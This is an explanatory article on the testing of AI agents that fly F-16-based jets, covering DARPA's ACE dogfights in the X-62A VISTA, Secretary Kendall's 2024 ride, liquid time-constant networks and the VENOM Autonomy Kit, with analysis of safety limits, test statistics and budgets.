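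The trials had also given agents exact values for everything, whereas readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers contain small errors. These errors grow when an agent uses changes in a value, as Lockheed Martin's agent did over intervals of a fifth of a second. If each reading of an angle can be wrong by 0.1 degrees, the change between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, so the estimated turn rate can be off by 1 degree a second. Turbulence also moves the aircraft without any command from the agent. At 246 meters a second, an upward gust of 5 meters a second changes the angle at which the air meets the wing by about 1.2 degrees, and the lift changes before the agent can react.

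Hefron told reporters that the early simulations had no rule about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added one before the flights.

Engineers normally correct a simulator until it matches the aircraft, but with the X-62A they could also make the aircraft match the simulator. Even in tests of the F-16, the X-62A flew as a simulated F-16. Cotting said this removed the quirks that distinguish one F-16 from another. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, said that agents send commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model", in a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The imitation helps with model error but not with gusts, and it adds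 some delay. Standard F-16s have no such system, so an agent that flies well in the X-62A could still fly less well in one.

### December 2022: the first flights

On 9 December 2022, a pilot flying the X-62A over the Mojave Desert handed control to an AI agent for the first time. Less than two hours later, the jet took off again with a different agent. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* dates the campaign to 1–16 December, probably because the teams had planned to start on the 1st.

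Two programs shared the aircraft. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the maker of Falco, in 2021. The other program, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations, tested agents on navigation and on one-on-one combat beyond visual range, also against a simulated opponent. Edwards Air Force Base reports 12 flight tests in all, while Breaking Defense reports about eight sorties for ACE and about six for the laboratory.

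Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes one from its early test flights, in which pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. A jet 1,000 feet behind its opponent and 200 feet per second faster catches up in five seconds, and it must aim and break away before then. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the opponent, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says this immediately improved precision and safety at the next tests. Falco had won the trials by pressing its attacks at very short range, so the fault may have carried over from simulated fights, where collisions killed nobody, though that is a guess.

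Shield AI's correction is an example of the feedback loop that the X-62A made possible. Engineers compared the jet's behavior with the simulator's predictions, then used the flight data to improve both the agents and the models of the aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *AI-Piloted Aviation* credits the laboratory with building simulation environments for ACE and the interfaces that connected agents to the full-size jet. A changed agent first flew in software alone, then in a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real aircraft equipment to a simulated flight. The X-62A helped with this step because it could act as its own simulator on the ground.

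Engineers could swap agents in minutes and fly an updated one within hours. Lockheed Martin's team had needed up to a month to train one specialist for the AlphaDogfight Trials, so an update made in hours was probably an adjustment to an existing agent, or to the code around it, rather than a new agent trained from scratch. After ACE, Lockheed Martin again reported developing and testing updates in hours in another project on the same jet, according to The Aviationist (2026).

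### A network that changes its own reaction speed

ACE also tested a newer kind of neural network, the liquid time-constant network, in a fighter. In 2022, an AI research partnership between the Department of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed a team to take part. Search reports that the team trained and flew its network within six months; training for ACE could otherwise take years.

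Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced the design, which they based loosely on models of the nervous systems of small animals. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal state forward in time and so keeps some memory of earlier inputs. The state x of each neuron changes according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

where τ and A are values that training sets, and f is the output of a small neural network that depends on the current input and on the states of the neurons. The first term pulls the state back toward zero, while fA pushes it toward A. Since f appears in both terms, it also alters how quickly the neuron responds. The effective time constant is

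τ / (1 + τf)

If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the neuron's time constant is 1 second. When an input raises f to 4, the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds. The input can therefore speed up or slow down each neuron, whereas a network with fixed time constants always reacts at the same speed. This might suit a dogfight, in which half a minute of maneuvering for position may lead to a pass that lasts a second or two.

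A computer calculates the state in small steps of length Δt:

new x = (x + Δt · fA) / (1 + Δt(1/τ + f))

Because f is positive, the divisor is always greater than 1, which keeps the state from growing without limit. Hasani and colleagues prove that each state stays within a fixed range set by A, however large the inputs become. They also found that the network outperformed other recurrent networks on most of the time-series prediction tasks they tried.

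The proof is reassuring but covers only the network's neurons. Bounded commands can still fly a jet into the ground, so this agent needed the X-62A's safety limits as much as any other. The six-month timeline is also weak evidence that the network learns faster than its rivals, because ACE had already fixed each agent's observations, controls, task and training method, leaving a new team free to concentrate on the network. The team did show that a newcomer with an unfamiliar design could use ACE's tools to go from a first idea to a live flight in half a year.

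### September 2023: against crewed F-16s

ACE kept flying in 2023 while it researched how far pilots trusted the agents. The program made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DARPA's 17 April 2024 joint statement with the Test Pilot School (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If about eight of the flights took place in December, some 13 followed in the new year. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. That count shows how much of the work was revising the software between flights, though it doesn't measure progress.

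In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot for the first time. The engagements took place over a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The testers began with defensive maneuvers by the agent, then moved on to offensive ones before allowing the jets to meet nose to nose. Some fights started on equal terms, and others started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

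In the nose-to-nose fights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That was almost certainly their closing speed, with each flying at about 600 miles an hour. An F-16 flying at 1,200 miles an hour would have a turn radius of more than three kilometers even at 9 g, which is too wide for a dogfight. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2 and places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the official statement supports neither claim.

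The real fights kept a margin of 2,000 feet between the jets, four times what training rules require. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, jets that far apart are 1.1 seconds from a collision if neither turns. In simulation, Falco had sometimes come within 100 feet of its opponent. An unidentified speaker in DARPA's video said that the agents had broken none of the training rules. The wider margin took away the tactic that had contributed most to Falco's victory, so the flights tested a more disciplined kind of fighting than the trials had.

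During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent. Hefron said they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. This is good evidence that the agents behaved predictably enough for an experienced pilot to leave them alone at high speed near another aircraft. The agents may still have been disengaged automatically, because the simulation system could switch itself off when the jet crossed a limit, and DARPA did not publish how often this happened.

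DARPA did not publish a winner. Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, declined to give a win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron added that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the testing. That is a fair point, since tests that built up in set stages, with some unequal starts, would not give a simple score. But without results, outsiders can judge whether the agents flew safely but not how well they fought.

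Kendall said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). He was describing a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and did not say whether the fights had been real or simulated. In April 2024, Hefron told reporters that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, so Kendall may have meant simulated fights. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told The War Zone in April 2024 that his company's agent won 99.9 percent of engagements, but he was promoting a product and did not say under what conditions.

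Kendall attributed the AI's advantage to speed, saying that it acts in a microsecond while the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second. His comparison leaves out the time a jet takes to respond to its controls, whoever is flying it. The agents in the AlphaDogfight final also changed their controls ten to fifty times a second, or once every 20 to 100 milliseconds. An agent probably does react faster than a person, but by tenths of a second at most, which can still matter when two jets are a second apart.

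The delay in publication has caused some confusion about dates. In the National Air and Space Museum's magazine, Strauss (2024) placed the combat demonstration in mid-April, when DARPA and the Air Force disclosed it. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* correctly dates the fight to September 2023 and the disclosure to 17 April 2024. Strauss's mistake is understandable, because ACE was still flying the X-62A in the spring of 2024.

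### One aircraft and a helpful opponent

The Air Force could use the X-62A to show that an agent was able to fly a fighter, but would struggle to prepare a large fleet of uncrewed aircraft with it. There is only one X-62A, so a crack in its airframe could have stopped the whole effort. Cotting could fly it twice a day at best, and the school also needed it for its students. Search describes flights that took months of planning, millions of dollars of flight time and coordination among dozens of organizations.

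In ACE's 2023 dogfights, the crewed F-16 also supplied the agents with its own position and motion, which no enemy would do, so they did not have to find it with radar or cameras. They received fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data every second. That data has to be converted into a form an agent can use, and it will contain mistakes. Radar can be ambiguous about distance and speed, warning receivers raise false alarms, and an infrared camera may lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the X-62A later flew intercepts with a live infrared sensor.

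Ordinary F-16s already carry combat sensors, and with several of them, a fault in one would not halt the testing. An agent could also use its jet's radar to find an opponent, so the opposing jet would no longer have to report its position and its pilot could try to hide.

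## April and May 2024: the Air Force secretary's flight in an AI-controlled jet

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in the spring after its first dogfights against crewed F-16s. On 9 April 2024, at a hearing on the service's 2025 budget, he told the Senate Appropriations Committee's defense panel that he would soon ride in an F-16 under AI control. "There will be a pilot with me who will just be watching," he said, according to Copp (2024), in *AI-operated fighter jet will fly Air Force secretary on test run*, and he hoped that neither of them would need to fly the aircraft. Copp described the jet only as one of the F-16s that the service had converted for drone flight. Later that month, Edwards Air Force Base identified it as the X-62A.

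Kendall made the flight on 2 May, after a morning of briefings and questions from students at the Test Pilot School. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that they reported nothing until the flight was over. The Associated Press's eyewitness account, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* (Copp, 2024), describes an hour-long flight at more than 550 miles an hour, with turns that subjected Kendall to 5 g. His jet flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 1,000 feet of each other.

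Kendall sat in front and a safety pilot sat behind him. Six days later, Kendall told an audience in Washington that a button on his stick had started the automation and that they had tried "about 10 or a dozen different situations", DefenseScoop reported. In a Fox News opinion piece, Rebecca Grant wrote that a human flew the takeoff and landing, and quoted Kendall as saying that the automation ran for "a minute or two" at a time. By these figures, the agents flew the jet for roughly 10 to 24 minutes of the hour, and each run was long enough for roughly two to four full circles at 5 g. At least one of the agents came from Shield AI, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024).

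The Air Force published two versions of its account, which differ on how much the humans did. In one, Hatch and Kozaitis write that neither man on board touched the controls during "the entire test flight", a claim repeated in Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight*. In the other, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, they limit the claim to "several test runs". The narrower version is almost certainly right, because it fits both the human takeoff and the repeated switching on and off.

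The 1,000-foot distance is half the margin the testers had kept in the nose-to-nose fights of September 2023, but twice what training rules require. Two jets meeting head-on at 550 miles an hour each would close that distance in about 0.6 seconds. The testers may have grown more confident over the winter, or the jets may have been that close only when they were not pointing at each other.

### An old headline and the July 2026 flights

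The headline about an AI-operated jet that "will fly" the Air Force secretary on a "test run" dates from April 2024 and refers to Kendall's flight in the X-62A, which took place about three weeks later. DARPA and the U.S. Air Force did not announce a ride by any secretary when they announced the VENOM flights on 16 July 2026. The VENOM jets are single-seat and have no room for a passenger.

The two stories are easy to confuse. Copp's phrase about F-16s converted for drone flight fits the VENOM jets at least as well as the X-62A, and Military Times illustrated the April 2024 story with a photograph of an F-16 at Eglin, where VENOM is based. Kendall also happened to speak about AI in combat on the day of the VENOM announcement, in an online talk that the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026) lists for that afternoon. In the talk, Kendall, who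 had left office more than a year earlier, retold the story of his ride.

His successor, Troy Meink, has flown at Eglin, but there is no known report of him flying, or planning to fly, in an AI-controlled jet. On 21 November 2025 he rode in the back seat of an F-15EX, a crewed fighter, according to the 53rd Wing (2025), one of the two units that run VENOM at the base. He was there to learn about the tactics the wing is developing for that aircraft, as the Department of War's *Flying High* confirms. Meink is also an amateur pilot, and flew his own RV-8, a small propeller aircraft, to an air show in July 2026, according to German (2026), in *Engineering the Future Force*.

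### "Roughly an even fight"

In May 2024, Kendall said that "it was roughly an even fight" between the agents and the opposing pilot, whom he called very good and credited with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought a less experienced pilot would have lost. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* reports his description of one engagement, in which the two jets chased each other around a circle, each trying to fly slightly better than the other and get into position to launch a missile.

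On 16 July 2026, he went further, Military Times reported. He said he had learned that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least" and would beat an inexperienced or tired pilot.

The second verdict is stronger, but Kendall offered it as the lesson of the same flight. An agent that holds its own against a very good pilot is about as good as that pilot. That makes it as good as the best pilots only if its opponent was one of them, and Kendall had not said so in 2024. With the words "at this at least", Kendall also limited his claim to the kind of maneuvering he had watched. He is an engineer and former Army officer rather than a fighter pilot, and by 2026 he had published a book arguing that automated weapons are the future of warfare. He could still be right. Copp reported in 2024 that some of the agents on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but did not describe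 the conditions.

The reported load of 5 g is another reason to interpret the result cautiously. An opponent who used the F-16's full 9 g, even for a few seconds, should have gained a large advantage. If the fight stayed even, the opponent was probably flying within similar limits, either because the test required it or to save energy. The result would then show that the agent could fly a restricted aircraft about as well as an expert could, but not how it would perform against an expert using the F-16's full performance.

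The result was even, whereas in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials a pilot roughly as experienced as Kendall's opponent lost 5–0 to Heron's agent. The two contests used different agents and weapons, and a handful of fights can't establish a trend. Still, some narrowing would be expected, because real aerodynamics and safe distances ruled out the close head-on gun attack that had worked so well for the agent in simulation.

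### Bouncing off the floor

Kendall seems to have been most impressed by how the agent handled the hard deck, or floor, which was at 10,000 feet on his flight. Both jets lost height as they pulled g, and when they reached the floor, Kendall said, "the AI would pop the airplane back up and go back into the maneuver".

At the floor, a pilot can no longer descend to keep up speed in a hard turn, and has to ease the turn, slow down or do a little of both.

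A short climb can cost surprisingly little. If a jet at load factor n banks at an angle μ, the upward part of its lift is nW cos μ and the sideways part, which turns it, is nW sin μ, where W is its weight. In a level 5 g turn, the bank angle is about 78 degrees. The upward part then equals the weight, and the sideways part is 4.9 times the weight. If the jet rolls back to 60 degrees and keeps pulling 5 g, the figures change as follows:

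- The upward part rises to 2.5 times the weight, which accelerates the jet upward at 1.5 g. Starting from level flight, it gains about 30 meters in two seconds.
- The sideways part falls only to 4.3 times the weight, so at 550 miles an hour the turn slows from about 11 degrees a second to 10.

In those two seconds the jet loses less than three degrees of turn. A pilot or agent that judges the moment well can pull up at the floor and keep fighting, while one that reacts late has to pull up harder and may lose its position. This is a plausible account of what Kendall saw, but he did not describe the maneuver in enough detail to confirm it.

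It is also unclear from his story what produced the behavior. The agent may have learned it from a penalty for flying too low, like the one Lockheed Martin's team had used in its simulator, or separate software may have corrected the agent's commands. The jet's automatic safety trip is a less likely cause, because it would have switched the agent off instead of letting it return to the maneuver. Whatever the cause, the behavior was an improvement on that of Heron's agents in the early simulated contests.

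### What a dozen runs can show

A flight like this can reveal a serious fault, which is one reason to make it. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Copp that until an agent actually flies, "it's all guesswork". But a flight without trouble gives much less information about how often trouble would occur.

Suppose that all twelve of Kendall's runs went well, in the sense that the safety pilot never had to step in. An agent that went wrong in one run out of 20 would still have a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) of getting through twelve without a problem. The usual way to express this is to ask for the highest failure rate p that would leave at least a 5 percent chance of n clean runs:

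p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twelve runs, p is 22 percent, so the flight alone can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, an agent that fails in one run out of five. Bringing p down to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, or 250 flights like Kendall's. By May 2024, the X-62A had made about two dozen similar flights.

Even this calculation overstates what the runs can show, because it treats each one as an independent sample of the fights an agent might face. Kendall's runs took place within one hour, in prepared situations and against one opponent. If several agents shared the flying, each also had fewer than twelve runs. The flight tested maneuvering more than the other parts of an air-combat pilot's job, such as finding the enemy. More than two years later, in August 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the X-62A had used infrared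 sensor data to guide itself into position against a T-38, a two-seat training jet.

Kendall's willingness to fly is weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than it looks, because the X-62A's automatic limits and the experienced pilot in the back seat would have protected him if the agent had flown badly. He said afterwards that he had felt "no apprehension", and those safeguards were much of the reason he had no need to. The flight does show that the test team trusted the whole arrangement enough to put the head of the service in it. Kendall himself does not treat one flight as sufficient. In the same talk in July 2026 he said that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time", through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

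### An audience in Congress

Copp writes that Kendall came to Edwards partly to make a "public statement of confidence" in AI's role in air combat. "It's a security risk not to have it," he said after landing. He had promised to take the flight at a budget hearing, when the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed jets and needed Congress to pay for it.

The flight drew attention, some of it the kind Kendall wanted. Grant praised him for keeping "a bold promise to the Senate" and presented the ride as a way to deter China. Other coverage was more mixed. Both Copp and Task & Purpose reported the flight alongside the Red Cross's warnings about autonomous weapons. Kendall had invited the comparison by saying he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, an ability the flight had hardly tested.

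None of these accounts links the ride to a vote or a change in funding, and the timing suggests that it had little practical effect. Kendall chose Anduril and General Atomics in April, before he flew, to build the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Air Force had been planning VENOM since at least 2023. The ride may have made those decisions easier to defend, but that is hard to measure.

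Kendall's later remarks about Washington also give little reason to expect much from a single demonstration. In March 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, he said that many of the members of Congress who control spending "really hate change", because they dislike telling colleagues that a program they funded last year will not happen. He also argued that the military fields nothing until one of the services wants to buy it, and that a service will drop whatever a political leader has forced on it as soon as that leader leaves. The Air Force kept both VENOM and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft after he left in 2025. By his reasoning, that decision is better evidence of support inside the service than his flight on 2 May 2024.

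## 2024 to early 2026: converting ordinary F-16s

In March 2023, three months after AI agents first flew the X-62A, the Air Force asked Congress for money to convert six ordinary F-16s. Major General Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, thought the X-62A was good for developing flight control. But "what we don't have on that aircraft is a lot of sensors," he said, according to Defense One's *How Self-Flying F-16s Will Enable Future Fighter Drones* (2023). The infrared intercepts that Ryan reported came more than three years later.

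The Air Force had already made an F-16 fly itself about five years before the request, in the Have Raider II program. With VENOM, it wanted AI agents to learn to use a fighter's own sensors, and it wanted software that could later run on other aircraft.

### Radar, warning receivers and six airframes

Dertien expected the VENOM jets to carry electronic warning equipment and an active electronically scanned array (AESA) radar, Aviation Today (2023) reported. An older fighter radar swings a dish from side to side. An AESA has a fixed face made up of many small transmitters, and it steers its beam by shifting the phase of the signal slightly from each transmitter to the next. If the transmitters are a distance d apart and the wavelength is λ, pointing the beam at an angle θ from straight ahead takes a phase step of

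Δφ = 2πd sin θ / λ

With transmitters half a wavelength apart, steering the beam 30 degrees to one side requires a phase step of 90 degrees between neighboring transmitters. Electronics can change this step far faster than a motor can turn a dish, so the radar can follow one aircraft, search another part of the sky and return to the first aircraft.

An agent using radar has to decide where to look, because time the radar spends on one opponent is time it can't spend searching for a second. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials never faced that choice, because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position. Electronic warning equipment picks up other aircraft's radar signals and can indicate roughly the direction they come from, but it usually gives a poor idea of distance. An agent that uses both has to combine the radar's measurements with this less precise information.

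Six jets also produce more data than one. Small Wars Journal describes this as the purpose of the fleet, since repeated flights by six aircraft should reveal far more "edge-case behavior" than flights by a single experimental jet. If a fault appeared on average once in 200 flights, ACE's 21 test flights with the X-62A would have had a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while six times as many flights would have a 47 percent chance.

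With a fleet, testers are also less likely to have no jet to fly. If each jet can fly on 60 percent of days, a program with one jet loses two days in five. With six jets, at least two would be available on 96 percent of days, and at least four, enough for a two-against-two fight, on 54 percent. This assumes that the jets break down independently. A fault in shared equipment could still ground the whole fleet.

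The generals' longer-term reason for using a standard aircraft was that they wanted one "core autonomy engine" for many types of aircraft, so that the service would not pay to develop the same software again for each. Air Force Times (2023) reported that Brigadier General Dale White, who ran the Air Force's fighter programs, said it would not "recreate the wheel every time we go to a different platform". A standard F-16 is a harder test of that idea than the X-62A, which can adjust its own responses to suit the agent flying it. The Air Force has since loosened its plan for a single engine, and six companies are now competing to supply the software for its uncrewed jets.

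The F-16s carry a pilot even though they are meant to develop software for uncrewed aircraft. Dertien explained that the pilot can fly the jet to and from the test area, so testing can begin before anyone has automated taxiing, takeoff and landing.

### Inside the VENOM Autonomy Kit

DARPA and the Air Force have described what the main parts of the VENOM Autonomy Kit do, but neither has published a diagram of it. Before any of the jets arrived, Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, said engineers would fit each F-16 with an "autonomous safety box" and then "drop in autonomy code" for a pilot to try out in flight, according to Sandboxx's *Project VENOM*. The box stays in the aircraft when the agents inside it are replaced.

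The Aviationist reports that the jet's flight control computer still handles the control surfaces. The simplest design would therefore feed the agent's commands into that computer where signals from the pilot's stick normally arrive. The computer would then apply its usual limits on load and angle of attack to the agent's commands as well as the pilot's. DARPA has not confirmed that the kit works this way.

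The other half of the interface connects to the mission systems, such as the radar. In an F-16C, much of this equipment exchanges data over a shared digital line built to the military standard MIL-STD-1553. One computer controls which device sends data and when. An additional device can read this traffic without disturbing it, so an agent can be given radar data relatively easily. Sending commands to the radar is harder, because they may have to pass through a computer whose software the team has not changed. DARPA credits the team with automating sensors as well as flight controls, which suggests that the kit can send some commands, though the agency does not list them.

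**Thrust.** The flight control computer moves the surfaces but does not set the engine's power, and this is why engineers had to add an auto-throttle. King singles it out as a new physical change to the aircraft. An agent without it could turn hard but would depend on the pilot to manage the jet's energy. The energy height from the earlier discussion of dogfights changes at the rate

P = v(T − D) / W

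where v is speed, T thrust, D drag and W weight. Take a jet flying at 246 meters a second with drag equal to 30 percent of its weight. If thrust is 90 percent of its weight, the jet gains the equivalent of 148 meters of height every second. If the engine produces almost no thrust, it loses 74.

The agent also has to plan these changes well ahead. Suppose the same jet is chasing an opponent in a straight line and closing at 200 feet per second. With almost no thrust, it slows by about 9.7 feet per second each second, so the gap shrinks by about 2,070 feet before the jet matches the opponent's speed. To settle 1,000 feet behind, it would have to cut power about 3,070 feet away, or earlier because an engine takes time to respond. Pilots had complained that Shield AI's agent closed in too fast when flying the X-62A, and an agent that could not move the throttle would have few ways to avoid the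 same mistake.

**Instrumentation.** The kit needs recording equipment because a bad maneuver can have several causes. The radar may have given a wrong position, the agent may have chosen the wrong maneuver, or the interface may have delivered the command late. To tell these apart, engineers need a record of what the agent received, what it commanded and what the aircraft did, all timed by the same clock. Major General Heather Pringle, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory, expected VENOM to also produce a lot of data about how pilots and machines work together. Some of the work on the jets was basic, such as the wiring change an engineer is making to an F-16 in a photograph published by Aerospace Testing International in April 2025.

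DARPA says a pilot can move between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch", but the handover needs careful design. An F-16 responds to pressure on the stick, and no pressure means roughly 1 g. If an agent is pulling 6 g and the pilot takes over without pulling on the stick, the jet immediately starts to return to 1 g. With a time constant of 0.3 seconds, the load would drop to 2.8 g in 0.3 seconds, a considerable jolt. The throttle poses a similar problem if the pilot's lever doesn't match the agent's engine setting. Designers can solve both problems by blending from one set of commands to the other, but DARPA has not described how the kit handles the handover.

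### Leaving the core software alone

DARPA and the Air Force emphasize that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which matters most for safety approval. Aircraft software is slow to approve partly because a change in one place can disrupt something elsewhere, such as the timing of a calculation, so engineers must retest much that they did not mean to change. A machine-learning agent makes approval harder still because nobody can fully check its decisions.

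Keeping the agent separate is one way to avoid this problem. If the jet stays inside its flight envelope under every possible sequence of commands that the kit will pass on, it stays inside under any agent, because an agent can only choose among those sequences. Engineers would then have to make the argument once for the kit, rather than for every new agent. The simulator tests that King described had the same goal.

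Testing alone can't prove such a claim. Even if an agent had only nine commands to choose from and chose ten times a second, it could issue about 3.5 billion different sequences in one second. Engineers have to rely on limits built into the aircraft, and the F-16's flight control software has been in service for decades. If the team had rewritten that software, they would have lost much of the benefit of that record.

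This argument is incomplete, because a jet can hit the ground or another aircraft without leaving its flight envelope. Preventing such collisions takes other limits and an attentive pilot.

A special version of the core software for six jets would need its own engineers and tests, and each time the Air Force updated the rest of the F-16 fleet, someone would have to add the changes to the special version too. VENOM should avoid most of this expense, but neither DARPA nor the Air Force has given a figure for the savings.

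Coleman made the boldest claims about speed. She said that if the Air Force waited for certification in the usual way, "maybe you would do one drop a year", a drop being a new delivery of code, whereas VENOM would allow "tens of thousands" a week. She can't have meant drops tested in flight, because six jets flying twice every weekday would make only 60 flights a week. She may have been counting versions tried in simulation, or exaggerating. Even one new version per flight would be far more frequent than one a year.

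She explained why she wanted that pace in Airman Magazine's *Command Interview*, using hypersonic weapons as an example. The military flew perhaps one hypersonic test every six months, and teams put so many variables into each that success was nearly impossible. She wanted small, frequent tests because a team that changes one thing at a time knows what went wrong when a test fails. Likewise, if a new version of an agent differs from the last only in how it judges closing speed, and it overshoots, the engineers know to check that change.

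Leaving the jet unchanged also has a disadvantage. Engineers designed the F-16's radar modes and displays for people, so an agent using the existing software may have to accept data in the form and at the rate that suited a pilot. How much this limits the agents will depend on what the interface can access.

### Contractors, aircraft and money

DARPA attributes the kit to "multiple performers" (companies, universities or laboratories that work for the agency) under ACE, but the July 2026 announcement doesn't name them. Several organizations had built equipment for the X-62A under ACE, and some of them may have worked on the kit, but this is a guess. DARPA identifies Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory as deputy program manager for VENOM and AIR. He thanked industry, the office that manages the aircraft, and the test and maintenance crews at Eglin.

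The VENOM aircraft are F-16Cs, whereas the X-62A began as a two-seat F-16D from a production batch called Block 30. Eglin and DARPA do not identify the VENOM jets' block in their releases. The block would be useful to know because the F-16C has been in production since the 1980s, and its radar and computers vary a good deal from one block to another.

The best public evidence on cost is the budget the Air Force proposed in March 2023. For fiscal year 2024, it asked for $47.4 million for research and development and $2.5 million to support acquisition. Defense One reported that much of the money would go toward preparing the jets and the test ranges at Edwards. The Air Force planned to spend a further $17 million to $19 million a year from 2025 to 2028, for a five-year total of about $120 million. The 2025 request was just under $17 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall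 Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16*.

These figures are requests and plans, not records of what the Air Force spent. They may also leave out part of the kit's cost, since contractors developed it under a DARPA program. The $120 million total works out to $20 million for each of the six jets, but that includes years of testing as well as the conversion.

VENOM is cheap compared with the program it supports, Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2024, the Air Force planned to spend $8.9 billion on that program over five years and hoped to pay less than $28 million for each aircraft. VENOM's five-year budget would buy about four aircraft at that price.

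The Air Force had not chosen a base for the program when it made its first request, although the budget already included 118 staff positions at Eglin. Eglin suited the program because it had developmental and operational testers on one site, and the Air Force was already testing autonomous software there in the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. Brewer and King's *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing* also mentions an existing proving ground at the base for autonomy data and AI experiments.

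### Two years from delivery to flight

*New in 2024* (Losey, 2023) reported that the Air Force planned autonomous flight tests for the coming year, and Potomac Officers Club's *Air Force Eyes Autonomous Flight Tests in 2024* linked those plans to VENOM. However, no AI agent flew the VENOM jets in 2024 or 2025.

| Date | What happened or what the Air Force expected |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | First budget request |
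| December 2023 | Plans for autonomous flight tests in 2024 |
| 1 April 2024 | First three F-16s have arrived at Eglin |
| 1 April 2025 | Last of the six lands; three are in modification |
| October 2025 | A fully modified jet might be ready to begin testing |
| June 2026 | First flights of modified jets |

Congress's late passage of the 2024 defense budget may have caused part of the early delay. Aviation Today lists VENOM as a "new start", and the military generally can't begin a new program while it is running on stopgap funding. The budget became law on 23 March 2024, almost six months late, and the first three jets were at Eglin little more than a week later. This timing is consistent with the program having waited for the money, but doesn't prove it.

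Officials were by then more careful about dates. In April 2024, an Eglin spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the project's managers "don't want to speculate" about when the jets would be ready. A year later, the magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* reported that the first three were still being modified. King nevertheless wrote that a fully modified aircraft would be ready to begin testing "possibly within only 18 months" of the first arrivals, which meant around October 2025.

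The first flights came in June 2026, about 26 months after those arrivals. The program may have met its target or missed it by as much as eight months, depending on what the target meant and when ground tests began. King wrote of being ready for testing, not for flight, and in the same article he placed ground tests of a fully modified jet before any flying. Aerospace Testing International took October 2025 to be the date for flight tests, which would make the program eight months late. If the target was for ground tests, a jet that began them that month and spent eight months in them would have met it and still flown in June. The U.S. Air Force reported in July 2026 that getting VENOM into the air had taken "months of ground testing" of the engines and other systems, but it did not say when the ground tests began.

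Neither DARPA nor the Air Force acknowledged or explained any delay when they announced the flights. The modification itself seems to have been the slow part, since three jets had already spent up to a year at Eglin and none had been finished. King quotes Major Trent McMullen, a division chief in the 40th Flight Test Squadron, calling that work the result of a "rigorous design phase". The first conversion may well have taken far longer than later ones, because the engineers had to work out where everything would go.

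Trimble reported in *USAF VENOM Delivery Launches New Path For Autonomy Development* that, when the first three jets arrived, the Air Force expected AI pilots to be ready for operational service by the end of fiscal year 2028. Starting flights in June 2026 instead of October 2025 cut the time for tests before that deadline from three years to about two years and three months.

### How many of the six have flown

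The Air Force assigned six jets to the program, and a base spokesperson confirmed in April 2025 that all six had reached Eglin. Reports differ on how many have been converted. Svan (2026) writes that six F-16s "were modified" and that "the jets" flew for the first time in June, which would mean that all six have flown. But The Aviationist reported on 16 July that the first modified F-16 had flown and that six "will be modified".

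The official announcements fall between these accounts. DARPA describes the jet in its July tests as one of a group the program has already converted. The Air Force uses the plural for the aircraft that began flying in June but gives no number. Svan may have combined that plural with the well-known total of six, and The Aviationist may have repeated the future tense of older releases.

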